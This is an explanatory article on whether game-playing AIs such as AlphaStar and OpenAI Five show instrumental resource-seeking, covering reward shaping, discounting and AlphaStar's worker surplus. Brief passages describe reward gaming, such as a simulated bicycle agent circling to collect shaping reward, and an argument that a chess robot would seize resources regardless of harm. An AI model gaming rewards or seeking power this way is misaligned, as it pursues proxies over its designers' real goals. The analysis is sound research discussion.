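# Resource and territory control by superhuman and expert-level game-playing AI

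## What it means for a game-playing program to value resources

Computer programs play many strategy games at or above the level of human experts. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go, and its AlphaStar plays the real-time war game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a five-against-five fantasy battle game, and Meta's CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. In all of these games the programs accumulate things a person might call wealth or land, such as minerals, gold, provinces, captured pieces and surrounded points. Some people read this play as early evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, including resources. Skeptics answer that the rules of the games, the training rewards or the records of human play are enough to explain it.

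Deciding between these readings requires a few terms from machine learning and a careful account of how resources relate to winning.

### Learning to play a small game

An invented dice game, Raid, can illustrate the terms. Red and Blue take turns, and on each turn a player either gathers one coin or attacks. The attacker rolls a die, adds two for every coin in hand, and wins the game with a total of six or more or loses it otherwise. An attack therefore succeeds one time in six with no coins, half the time with one coin, five times in six with two, and always with three or more. Players cannot discard coins, and a player with five or more must offer the opponent a free attack before doing anything else.

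Reward is the number that training pushes an agent to maximize over time. The simplest choice for Raid is a win-only reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with nothing along the way. In a game of thousands of moves, a beginner program can learn very little from this reward, because one number at the end has to account for everything that came before. Designers therefore sometimes use a shaped reward, which also gives credit for intermediate events, such as 0.1 for each coin. Shaping makes learning faster, but it can also teach the wrong behavior. Against a Blue who never attacks, for example, winning would end the game and stop Red from collecting more coins. If future coins count in full, Red gets the most reward by gathering forever and never winning.

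The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses the agent's next action from what it observes. In Raid, its inputs are both players' coins, and its outputs are the probabilities of gathering and attacking. Many programs also train a value function, a learned estimate of the reward or final score still to come from a given position. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, that estimate is a probability of winning. If Red has two coins and the move, and Blue has one coin, Red's correct value is 5/6.

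One common way to learn such estimates is to nudge the value of each position toward the value of the position that came after it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ the later one, and α a small step size. At the end of a game, the actual result replaces V(s′), and over many games the results affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. Positions with two coins lead to wins more often than positions with none, so their estimates rise without anyone programming in that coins are good. A policy that picks moves leading to higher estimates then starts to collect coins, and a program need not do more than this to "value" a resource.

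Many agents also discount the future. They multiply the value of a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The discount horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still count, is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Suppose Red has one coin and faces the timid Blue. Red wins with probability 0.5 by attacking now, or 0.83 by gathering once more and attacking next turn. If γ is 0.5, the delayed attack is worth 0.42, so Red should attack now. If γ is 0.9, it is worth 0.75, so Red should gather first. A training setting like γ can therefore change how much a program gathers, even when the goal and the rules stay the same.

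The value of a resource also depends on the opponent. In self-play, an agent trains on games against current or past copies of itself. Gathering up to three coins works well while those copies rarely attack, but may not once they have learned to. For example, if Red has two coins and Blue has one, Red can attack and win five times in six. If Red fetches a third coin instead, Blue attacks first and wins half the time.

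Imitation learning works without any reward. It trains a policy to predict what human players did in recorded games, so if people liked to hoard three coins before attacking, the copy hoards three coins as well, whether or not hoarding wins. Designers can combine imitation with reward by means of a KL penalty, a training or planning cost that grows as the agent's action probabilities π move away from a reference policy, here a policy h that imitates humans:

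KL(π‖h) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/h(a)]

The sum runs over the possible actions a. If the agent maximizes its win probability minus λ times this penalty, its best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to h(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the chance of winning after that action. In the position with two coins against one, attacking wins with probability 5/6 and gathering with probability 1/2. If human players nevertheless gathered there 90% of the time and attacked 10% of the time, the agent attacks 76% of the time with λ at 0.1 and 18% of the time with λ at 0.5. An observer could easily attribute the more heavily penalized agent's hoarding to the usefulness of coins, when most of it comes from the human records.

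### Three relations between a resource and victory

Even if a trained program learned to gather coins without imitating people, the coins can relate to winning in quite different ways.

If the rules changed so that whoever holds more coins after twenty turns wins, gathering coins would be the same as playing to win. An observer who saw the program gather coins would learn only that it plays to win.

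Suppose the designers restore the original rules but add 0.1 to the program's reward for each coin. Having coins no longer counts as winning, but it does earn part of the reward, so training would favor gathering coins even if they were no help in an attack.

Finally, suppose the original rules stay and the program is rewarded only for winning. A coin then brings no reward and doesn't count toward the result. It only improves an attack's chance of success, so it has purely instrumental value, meaning value as a means to a further goal. One resource can be valuable in several of these ways at once, which is a large part of why the real games are hard to interpret.

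### What an extra unit is worth

A natural measure of a resource's instrumental value in a game is the probability of winning with the resource minus the probability of winning without it, with the rest of the position and both players' policies held fixed. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the standard measure of the value of information in the same form, as the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it.

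Say that Blue has no coins, that Red's policy is to attack this turn, and that Blue takes any free attack on offer.

| Red's coins | Red's chance of winning | Value of the latest coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | |
| 1 | 1/2 | +1/3 |
| 2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | +1/6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5/6 | −1/6 |

The first two coins are very valuable. The fourth is worth nothing, because three already make the attack certain, and the fifth is harmful, because it gives Blue a free attack that succeeds one time in six. A well-trained program rewarded only for winning should be indifferent to the fourth coin and avoid the fifth. If the reward also adds 0.1 per coin, the program should take the fourth, and at 0.2 per coin it should take the fifth too, even though it will lose some games as a result.

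A player who makes the best decisions loses nothing by holding a coin it can throw away unnoticed. For such a player, a resource can have negative value only if it is hard to get rid of or if opponents react to it. Similarly, in the idealized models that Bostrom describes, information never has negative value because an agent can always ignore it, but those models assume that other agents cannot see into the one that holds it.

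The table also shows the value of a coin already in hand, which differs from the value of using a turn to fetch one. In the position with two coins against one, a third coin in hand would raise Red's chances by 1/6, but using a turn to get it lowers them by 1/3. In the large games, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to rely on a program's own value function, despite its errors, or play a position out many times and count the wins.

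### The convergence thesis and the skeptics

The argument that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources goes back to "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. More space, time, free energy and matter would help with almost any goal, so the robot will try to get them, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues more briefly that if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help the agent play better, then it should try to get more resources. Most of these resources are outside the game. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's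 website, mentions computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. A program whose only actions are chess moves can acquire none of these, so its play can directly show only how it treats resources inside the game.

In Bostrom's wording of the thesis, now the usual one, some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as it gave up nothing it cares about by doing so. Bostrom allows for exceptions, and one that matters for games is that agents competing with others of similar power may not benefit from acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by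 default?*, makes the "wide range" precise by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored over another. A means is convergent if such an agent would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent means, but thinks the claim has limited predictive use, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

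Skeptics mostly grant that resources are useful but dispute what follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain means would help with many goals from his claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad observes that money would serve most of a person's aims, yet most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a public exchange among AI researchers, Yann LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than objectives that designers build in. A more specific objection about games appears in *Instrumental convergence bounty*, an online discussion in which someone offered $100 for a convincing natural example. One participant proposed AlphaStar, and the conquest game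 Civilization IV also came up. The objection to Civilization was that taking over the world there is "just the actual goal", whereas the person offering the money wanted a case in which the agent could succeed without maximizing its power.

The same three questions therefore apply to each game-playing program. Did the designers reward only the result, or also the gold and the provinces? How much of the program's resource gathering came from human records, whether through imitation at the start or through a KL penalty that later kept its policy close to human habits? And what does the agent do when gaining another unit of a resource doesn't help it win, as with Red's fourth coin, or sets it back more than it helps?

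## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's workers, bases and map control

In StarCraft II, Blizzard Entertainment's science-fiction war game, resources play much the same role as coins in the original version of Raid. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Unspent minerals and territory don't count toward the result, and DeepMind gave AlphaStar no reward for either. Resources are therefore mainly a means to winning, although buildings are a partial exception, because a player with one building left has not yet lost. People who watched AlphaStar's first public games noticed that it built more workers than professionals consider sensible, and kept building them when it could have spent the money on a new base.

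### How the economy works

Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), starts with one base and a few workers, and sees only the parts of the map near their units and buildings. Workers gather minerals, which almost everything requires, and gas, which more advanced units also require. Players can spend these resources on more workers, soldiers or new bases.

A standard base has eight mineral patches. According to Blizzard's guide to the game, only one worker can mine a patch at a time. While that worker carries its load home, a second can mine, so two workers can share a patch with no loss. A third has to wait or look for a free patch. The forum post *Harvested minerals per minute* reports tests at one base, where the first worker on a patch brought in 38 to 45 minerals a minute. The second brought in just as much, the third brought in 30% to 75% as much, and no patch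 yielded more than about 105 minerals a minute. Blizzard puts saturation, the point at which further workers add nothing, at about three workers per patch.

If the first two workers on each patch bring in 42 minerals a minute each, and a full patch yields 105, a player's income per minute looks like this:

| Workers on minerals | One base | Two bases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 336 | 336 |
| 16 | 672 | 672 |
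| 24 | 840 | 1,008 |
| 32 | 840 | 1,344 |

A second base does not increase the income of a player with 16 workers. With 24 workers it adds 168 minerals a minute, and with 32 it adds 504.

For Protoss, a worker costs 50 minerals and takes 17 seconds to build. A Nexus, the main building of a new base, costs 400 and takes 100 seconds. (These seconds, like the minutes above, are on the game's older clock, which runs about 1.4 times as fast as a real one.) Suppose a player with one base wants both another worker and a Nexus. If income is I minerals a minute, buying the worker first delays the Nexus by 50/I minutes, and buying the Nexus first delays the worker by 400/I minutes. Let w be the extra income per minute from the worker, and n the extra income per minute from the Nexus. The worker should come first if

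w × 400/I > n × 50/I, that is, if w/50 > n/400.

The player should first buy whichever brings in more income per mineral spent. The 17th worker is the third on its patch and adds about 21 minerals a minute, so w/50 is 0.42. A Nexus lets each worker beyond the 16th move to an emptier patch and earn 42 instead of 21, so n is 21 times the number of surplus workers. The two purchases are equally good at eight surplus workers.

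However, the first base can produce about six more workers during the 100 seconds it takes to build a Nexus, so the player should count those too. On these figures, building another worker is better than saving for a base up to about the 18th worker. After that, saving is better, and a 25th worker earns nothing until the new base opens.

Real players rarely face such a clean choice, because they can keep building workers while they save, they also need soldiers, and workers and soldiers share one population limit. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who grew up playing the first StarCraft, points out that expanding early brings more income in the long run but leaves a player more open to attack. Still, the calculation shows that past a certain point, each additional worker delays something more valuable.

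### AlphaStar's reward and strength

DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post from January, the earlier version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. It played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map, so Wünsch, a Zerg specialist, was not playing his usual race. It could also see everything in its units' view at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map. Komincz then won a live game against a newer prototype that had to use a camera.

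*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later version of AlphaStar. This version played all three races through a camera-like view, with tighter limits on its speed. Its human opponents on Blizzard's official server did not know which player was the program. It was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the game's top league.

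AlphaStar played at an expert level, but not a superhuman one. It lost 29 of the 90 games in its final evaluation. Wünsch's rating, which Vinyals and colleagues used to check their method, was 6,336. In DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, Wünsch said that AlphaStar's control of units was precise but didn't feel superhuman, and MaNa said that he could still spot weaknesses.

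The later version of AlphaStar received a match reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount this reward because they wanted it to reflect the true goal of winning. Minerals, workers and bases carried no reward of their own, so they could influence training only by changing the result or the value function's prediction of it. In Raid, a low γ made Red attack before it had gathered enough coins. Without a discount, AlphaStar had no such reason to hurry, and building workers that helped only ten minutes later was rewarded in full if it led to a win. The only other rewards were for following build orders and unit choices from human games, regardless of how many resources those players had.

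The January agents had more complicated incentives. Most were rewarded only for the game's result, but DeepMind wanted variety and gave some agents their own objectives, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a particular unit. DeepMind did not list those units in its January post, so some agents may have had a direct incentive to build workers.

### More workers than professionals build

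Both versions learned by playing in what DeepMind calls a league, a large population of agents that compete with current and past copies of one another. Early in the January league, agents favored risky surprise attacks, such as building gun turrets beside the enemy's base. Later agents learned to beat these attacks and turned to other strategies. DeepMind's two examples are "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers" and sacrificing two Oracles, which are flying raiders, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

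After watching the matches, Irpan wrote that the agents never stopped building workers, even when this delayed their first expansion. Professionals had massed workers before, but they often stopped short of peak mining capacity because each extra worker brought in less, while AlphaStar kept building until it reached the cap. Other commentators counted the crowded mineral lines among its questionable decisions. At least one spectator also reported a surplus of Drones, the Zerg workers. The January agents played only Protoss, so this must refer to later games, which suggests that the habit continued after the first version.

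Irpan thought the surplus was not unreasonable, because spare workers provide redundancy against raids. If a raid kills eight workers, the table of incomes implies that a player who had 16 on one base drops from 672 minerals a minute to 336, losing half of the income, while a player who had 24 drops from 840 to 672, losing a fifth. Replacing eight workers from a single Nexus takes more than two minutes, so the first player's income stays low for a good part of a ten-minute game. The second player has spent 400 minerals on the eight extra workers, the price of a Nexus, but they add some income even if no raid comes.

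Nobody seems to have systematically measured how large AlphaStar's worker surplus was or how late it expanded. Vinyals and colleagues published a chart of the units that their Protoss agents built during training, but left out workers for clarity. The most detailed review of the later version's play is Liu (2021), *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, which goes through all 90 games of the final evaluation. Liu noted the order in which AlphaStar did things, but not when it took new bases or how many workers it had by then. A proper comparison with professionals would require both, and someone could still make it because the replays are public. For now, the claim that AlphaStar expanded late rests on the judgment of people who know the game well and watched it play.

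### What professionals made of it

Professional players compete for prize money, so they had good reason to copy AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers if it worked, and StarCraft fans discussed the habit at length in early 2019. At the end of 2020, one follower of the Global StarCraft II League (GSL), a leading professional tournament in South Korea, put the number of GSL games since the January 2019 demonstration at 1,003, and knew of none in which a player had built extra workers as insurance against raids. When players did have too many workers, it was because they were hemmed in and couldn't expand, were about to move the workers to a new base, or were preparing an attack.

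One fan compiled this informal tally, which covers every combination of races. The January agents played only Protoss against Protoss, so players might have copied AlphaStar directly in well under 1,003 of the games. Still, professionals had two years to adopt the surplus and didn't, which is decent evidence that it doesn't help humans against other humans. It is much weaker evidence about whether the surplus helped AlphaStar, whose opponents and abilities were different.

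### Why AlphaStar might have overbuilt

The extra workers may simply have been good economics, and the professionals may be wrong. A commenter on Young's blog post *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* said that building more workers than humans do "results in more wins". Extra workers do increase mineral income, up to the 24th worker, and they are ready to move as soon as a new base opens. But AlphaStar's wins can't show whether the extra workers helped, because it also had a large advantage in battle.

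Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured that advantage by comparing bursts of speed during combat. Professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute over five seconds, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa, without the wasted clicks that inflate human figures, and a player with that kind of control can win with a mediocre economy.

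Superior unit control could explain AlphaStar's surplus of workers. In the forum discussion *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*, one participant imagined an agent that handles its Stalkers, a basic Protoss soldier, so well that the only way to beat it is to kill its workers. Spare workers would protect that agent's one weak point, and it would still win battles after spending resources on them. An agent with ordinary control would do better to expand sooner. If so, AlphaStar and the professionals could both be right, because the value of a worker depends on the rest of the player's policy.

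The participant also proposed training agents under different speed limits to see whether all of them overbuild. Vinyals and colleagues later trained agents under limits ranging from a tenth of the usual number of actions to no limit. Their chart of the results shows how strong the agents were, but not how many workers they built.

Spare workers might also make up for poor scouting, because a player who doesn't know whether a raid is coming has to be ready for one. As Zerg, the later version of AlphaStar never sent a worker to scout and relied on its slow flying Overlords. As Terran, it mostly didn't scout. As Protoss, it scouted against Terran and Zerg, but Liu records no scouting against other Protoss players, the only matchup the January agents played. Liu suggests that AlphaStar may have kept its workers at home for the sake of income. That could be so, but the reward didn't count income,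 so training would have favored the habit only if it helped AlphaStar win.

A more recent article, *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, also lists scouting among the program's limitations, along with planning and changes of tactics. The live game against MaNa suggests similar limitations, since the prototype never found a good way to counter a transport ship that kept threatening its base. But AlphaStar could defend its workers very well once a fight had started. Liu describes a game in which enemy Zerglings, small and fast melee units, ran into its base, and the workers killed them all while losing only two of their own.

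The opponents in the league are probably the main reason AlphaStar built surplus workers. DeepMind reports both raids on workers and surplus workers from the same league. The later version also raided workers. In one game it killed 20 with three Adepts, which are light Protoss soldiers, and one Oracle. Liu observed that it would readily trade combat units for workers. Agents that train against copies of such a player have far more reason to keep spare workers than a person who is raided only occasionally.

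The way the league chose opponents would have strengthened the effect. For half of the main agents' games, Vinyals and colleagues picked past opponents with a probability that depended on how hard they were to beat. An opponent that the agent beats a fraction x of the time gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger positive p favors hard opponents more strongly. With p at 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so the agent meets the first opponent 25 times as often. This teaches the agent to avoid losing to anyone and rewards precautions against its hardest opponents, even if preparing less for them would win it more games on average.

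The league also contained exploiters, agents meant to find weaknesses in the main agents. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that AlphaStar's careful defensive walls of buildings came from reinforcement learning in general but "especially" from the exploiters, because an exploiter would probably slip through any gap. The same explanation would fit the workers, though nobody from DeepMind seems to have given it.

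Finally, the surplus could be an accident. Another reader of Young's post suspected that some of AlphaStar's strange habits had survived "for no particular purpose". This is plausible for a program that gets a single reward at the end of a game with thousands of actions. At an income of 672 minerals a minute, one extra worker delays a Nexus by about four and a half seconds. Such a short delay hardly changes the chance of winning, so training could take a very long time to remove the habit.

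AlphaStar may also have kept building workers because it had trouble saving. It nearly always had enough minerals for a worker, but at that income, saving for a new base (a Nexus) meant spending nothing for more than half a minute. The later version had clearly learned to save, since it opened most of its games with a second base. Copying human players is a less likely cause, because good players usually stop building workers earlier, although many of the human games AlphaStar learned from came from players far below professional level.

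Protection against raiders is the best-supported explanation for the extra workers, but all the evidence is circumstantial. DeepMind released replays from three stages of the later version's training, beginning with the agent that had only imitated people. Counting workers at the first expansion in each set would show whether the surplus came from imitating human games or from learning to win. To test whether the extra workers protected AlphaStar from raids or were an accident, someone would have to take positions from its games, remove the spare workers, and play the positions out many times against both human-like opponents and the league. If the workers raise the chance of winning only against the league, then building them made sense in training but was no longer useful by the time AlphaStar played people.

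### Bases and ground

Liu's list of openings gives some idea of how AlphaStar treated territory. Its first major step was a second base in 69 of the 90 games, made up of all 30 as Zerg, 25 of 30 as Terran and 14 of 30 as Protoss. Of the other 16 Protoss games, 14 were against Protoss players. In one of the other two, the opponent quit after one second, and in the other, AlphaStar started with Adept raids against a Terran player. The late expansions that people noticed in January may therefore be partly due to the matchup, and not only to the workers.

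AlphaStar also took bases in less obvious places. In one Terran game it lost a base early, then secretly built two more elsewhere and won. In another it hid a base in a distant corner and pulled ahead economically. This failed in a third game, when the opponent found the hidden base and killed the workers on their way to it. As Protoss, it once held so many bases, each with its own gun turrets, that it collected more resources than its Zerg opponent. Liu's notes are short and informal, but they are consistent with bases being a means to winning, since AlphaStar took more bases when it could hold them and replaced those it lost.

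Some of AlphaStar's expansion made no sense, though. Zerg players can cover the ground with creep, a substance that Terran players can't build on. In one game, an opponent spread creep over the spot where AlphaStar, playing Terran, would normally have put its next base. Starting in the tenth minute, AlphaStar repeatedly tried to build there for about five minutes, though every attempt failed, and it eventually lost. A player reasoning about how to win would have built somewhere else. AlphaStar seems to have learned to put a base in that spot without learning what to do when the spot is blocked.

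Liu also describes a game that AlphaStar lost despite having far more than its opponent. Near the end, its army and buildings put it in a strong position, and it led 135 to 38 on the game's population count. Each side then attacked the other's bases. The human player had fewer soldiers but destroyed buildings faster, and carefully kept some of their own out of reach. AlphaStar's army wandered around the map without finding those buildings. AlphaStar also didn't put up a building of its own in a remote corner, which could have kept it in the game.

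Liu concludes that AlphaStar had not learned the rule for victory. That may be too strong, since it won most of its games by following that rule. Races of this kind were probably rare in training, where a large army was nearly always enough to win. Rewarded only for winning, AlphaStar had learned to build up the things that usually lead to victory, and it kept relying on them when a single hidden building was worth more than most of its army.

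## Dota 2: OpenAI Five and the reward for gold and experience

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five's agents earned reward for gold, experience and enemy towers as well as for winning. Gold and experience don't count toward the result of a Dota 2 game, so these agents had the same kind of incentive as Red in the version of Raid with a bonus for each coin.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, in both games of a match in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting those its opponents abandoned. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17.

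### Lanes, gold and towers

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. The teams' bases are in opposite corners, connected by three paths called lanes. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Both sides constantly send out small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, which walk down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. Towers guard the lanes. The news site Synced (2018) counts 22, which makes eleven per side, with three in each lane and two beside the ancient. Attackers have to break through at least one lane's towers to reach the ancient.

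Heroes start out weak. They gain experience when enemies die nearby, which raises their level and improves their abilities, and they use gold to buy items such as weapons and armor. To get a creep's gold, a player has to land the killing blow, known as the last hit. Players can also deny a creep on their own side by killing it before an opponent gets the last hit. Players call the steady collection of gold from creeps "farming". Killing an enemy hero earns more gold, and a hero that dies loses some gold and has to wait before returning.

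Stronger heroes also farm faster. Berner and colleagues note that a hero that struggles to kill one creep early in the game can often kill many at once by the end. An early lead in gold can therefore grow, much like the advantage from an early second base in StarCraft. Human teams usually leave most of the gold to the heroes that gain the most from it and leave little for the others, called supports.

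### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI wanted a policy with the highest possible chance of beating professionals, but it trained the agents on a shaped reward. The team designed this reward at the start of the project from its own knowledge of Dota and later made only minor changes. In an early blog post, OpenAI (2018) described most of the reward's components as numbers that human players track to judge how they are doing. Human ideas about what matters in Dota therefore influenced training through the reward, although the agents learned by self-play without imitating recorded games.

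The table lists the most relevant entries. Team rewards go to all five heroes, and the others go only to the hero responsible. The last column gives the amount of gold that would earn the five heroes the same total reward at the same moment.

| Event | Reward | Recipient | Equivalent in gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team | 4,167 (at minute 0) |
| Collecting one gold | 0.006 | Hero | 1 |
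| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | Hero | 0.33 |
| Destroying a lane's outer tower | 2.25 | Team | 1,875 |
| Destroying a lane's middle tower | 3 | Team | 2,500 |
| Destroying a lane's inner tower | 4.5 | Team | 3,750 |
| Destroying a tower beside the ancient | 2.25 | Team | 1,875 |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16 | Hero | −27 |
| Dying | −1 | Hero | −167 |

Last hits are the main way to get gold, but their entry is negative because a hero that lands one also earns reward for the creep's gold and experience. OpenAI thought the total was too high, so the entry lowers it to about 0.4. Killing an enemy hero has a similar entry of −0.6.

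OpenAI then adjusted these numbers in several ways. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how much the heroes shared. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, which earns 0.6, while its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.12. With τ at 0.3, the collector receives 0.46 and each teammate 0.04. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.12, regardless of which hero picks up the gold. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training because heroes learned the basics faster when rewarded mainly for their own results.

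The second adjustment reduced rewards as the game went on. Heroes collect so much more late in the game than early on that training would otherwise have concentrated on the late game. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. The same amount of gold brings 0.216 times as much reward at minute 30 as at minute 0.

With full team spirit and no discounting, a win gives each hero the same reward as they would get if the team collected about 4,170 gold at minute 0, or about 19,300 gold at minute 30. If all eleven enemy towers fell at minute 30, each hero would receive a reward of 7.3, compared with 5 for the win.

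Finally, OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. Without this step, two teams could both earn large rewards by farming side by side and never fighting. The subtraction cancels those rewards if both teams farm equally well, but a team can still gain by collecting more than its opponents. Keeping 1,000 gold away from them is worth as much as collecting 1,000. The subtraction also turns a loss into −5, so winning and losing differ by 10, and the gold equivalents double to about 8,300 at minute 0 and 38,600 at minute 30.

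### A win half an hour away

These figures ignore discounting, which made a large difference. Berner and colleagues express the discount horizon in game time as H = T/(1 − γ), where T here is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its value. During training, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds.

The first game against OG lasted 38 minutes, so at the five-minute mark the win was still 33 minutes away. With a horizon of 180 seconds, which OpenAI used in many of its experiments, the reward for that win is discounted to about e^(−11) of its full value, less than the reward for a tenth of one gold piece. With a horizon of 840 seconds, it is discounted to about 0.09 of its full value, or about the reward for 510 gold.

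In the first minutes of a game, an agent with the shorter horizon therefore had almost no direct incentive to win. It farmed because gold and experience brought immediate reward and helped it collect more over the next few minutes. Its early farming is poor evidence that agents gather resources to reach a distant goal.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the last increases added little.

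Discounting also reduced the value of a postponed win. If a team that could win at minute 30 farms for another minute first, the delay lowers each hero's discounted reward by about 0.34 with a horizon of 840 seconds. To make up for that, the team would have to collect roughly 1,000 more gold and 1,000 more experience than its opponents in that minute. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the loss is 1.4, about four times as much. A dominant team might have gained slightly by stalling under the longer horizon, like Red against the timid Blue, but OpenAI Five generally pressed its advantage. It won the second game against OG in 21 minutes.

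### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Red's endless gathering against the timid Blue resembles what happened in a real experiment. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

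Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses that reward when it moves back. The bicycle would gain reward on one half of each circle and lose it on the other. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

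The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Over a game with states s₀ to s_N, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states, so the agent can change its total shaping reward only by changing where the game ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward but a potential of 1,000. The agent will prefer the ending with no reward. The potential therefore has to be zero wherever a game ends, and then shaping changes the total reward of every possible game by the same amount. The guarantee also extends to games with several players, where shaping neither adds nor removes Nash equilibria, which are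 combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In Raid, the designers could set Φ to 0.1 for each coin Red holds and to zero when the game ends. If Red gathers three coins and then attacks, it gains 0.3 as it gathers them and loses 0.3 at the end. The extra reward gives Red an early sign that coins are promising, but it adds up to zero over a finished game, however many coins Red gathered.

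Berner and colleagues modeled their reward loosely on this method, but say that its guarantee doesn't apply. The entry for health behaves roughly like a potential, since a hero gains reward by healing and loses it by getting hurt. But a hero that collects 1,000 gold earns a reward of 6 before the adjustments, and keeps that reward even after spending the gold or losing it by dying. Spending the gold adds a bonus of up to 0.6. OpenAI could have used a potential that counted all the gold a hero had ever collected, but then it would have had to take back all the reward from that potential at the end of the game. Because it didn't do this, a win with more gold collected earned more reward than an equally quick win with less.

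Training on this reward could also miss ways to win more often. While looking into a failed change to the network, a member of the team set 128 of its learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. The change left its shaped reward about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement.

### Land and castles in Generals.io

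Researchers have used potential-based shaping in Generals.io, a browser game about territory. Two players expand across a grid, each seeing only part of it, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's base, called the general. Every cell a player owns produces one soldier every 25 turns. Capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 soldiers, but the castle then produces one soldier every turn, as many as 25 ordinary cells, so it replaces those soldiers in 40 to 50 turns.

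Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate moves from 16,320 human games, and then improved it by self-play. They gave it a reward for winning or losing, shaped by the potential

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's holdings and its opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The potential is zero when the players are equal. An agent earns some reward when it takes a cell and loses that reward if the opponent takes the cell back.

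Without shaping, the agent mostly massed its army and attacked, and experienced players could fend it off. The shaped agent built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped version, and after further training it ranked among the top 25 players on the public leaderboard. It occasionally took this approach too far, as in one game where it started capturing castles without reacting to an attack already under way.

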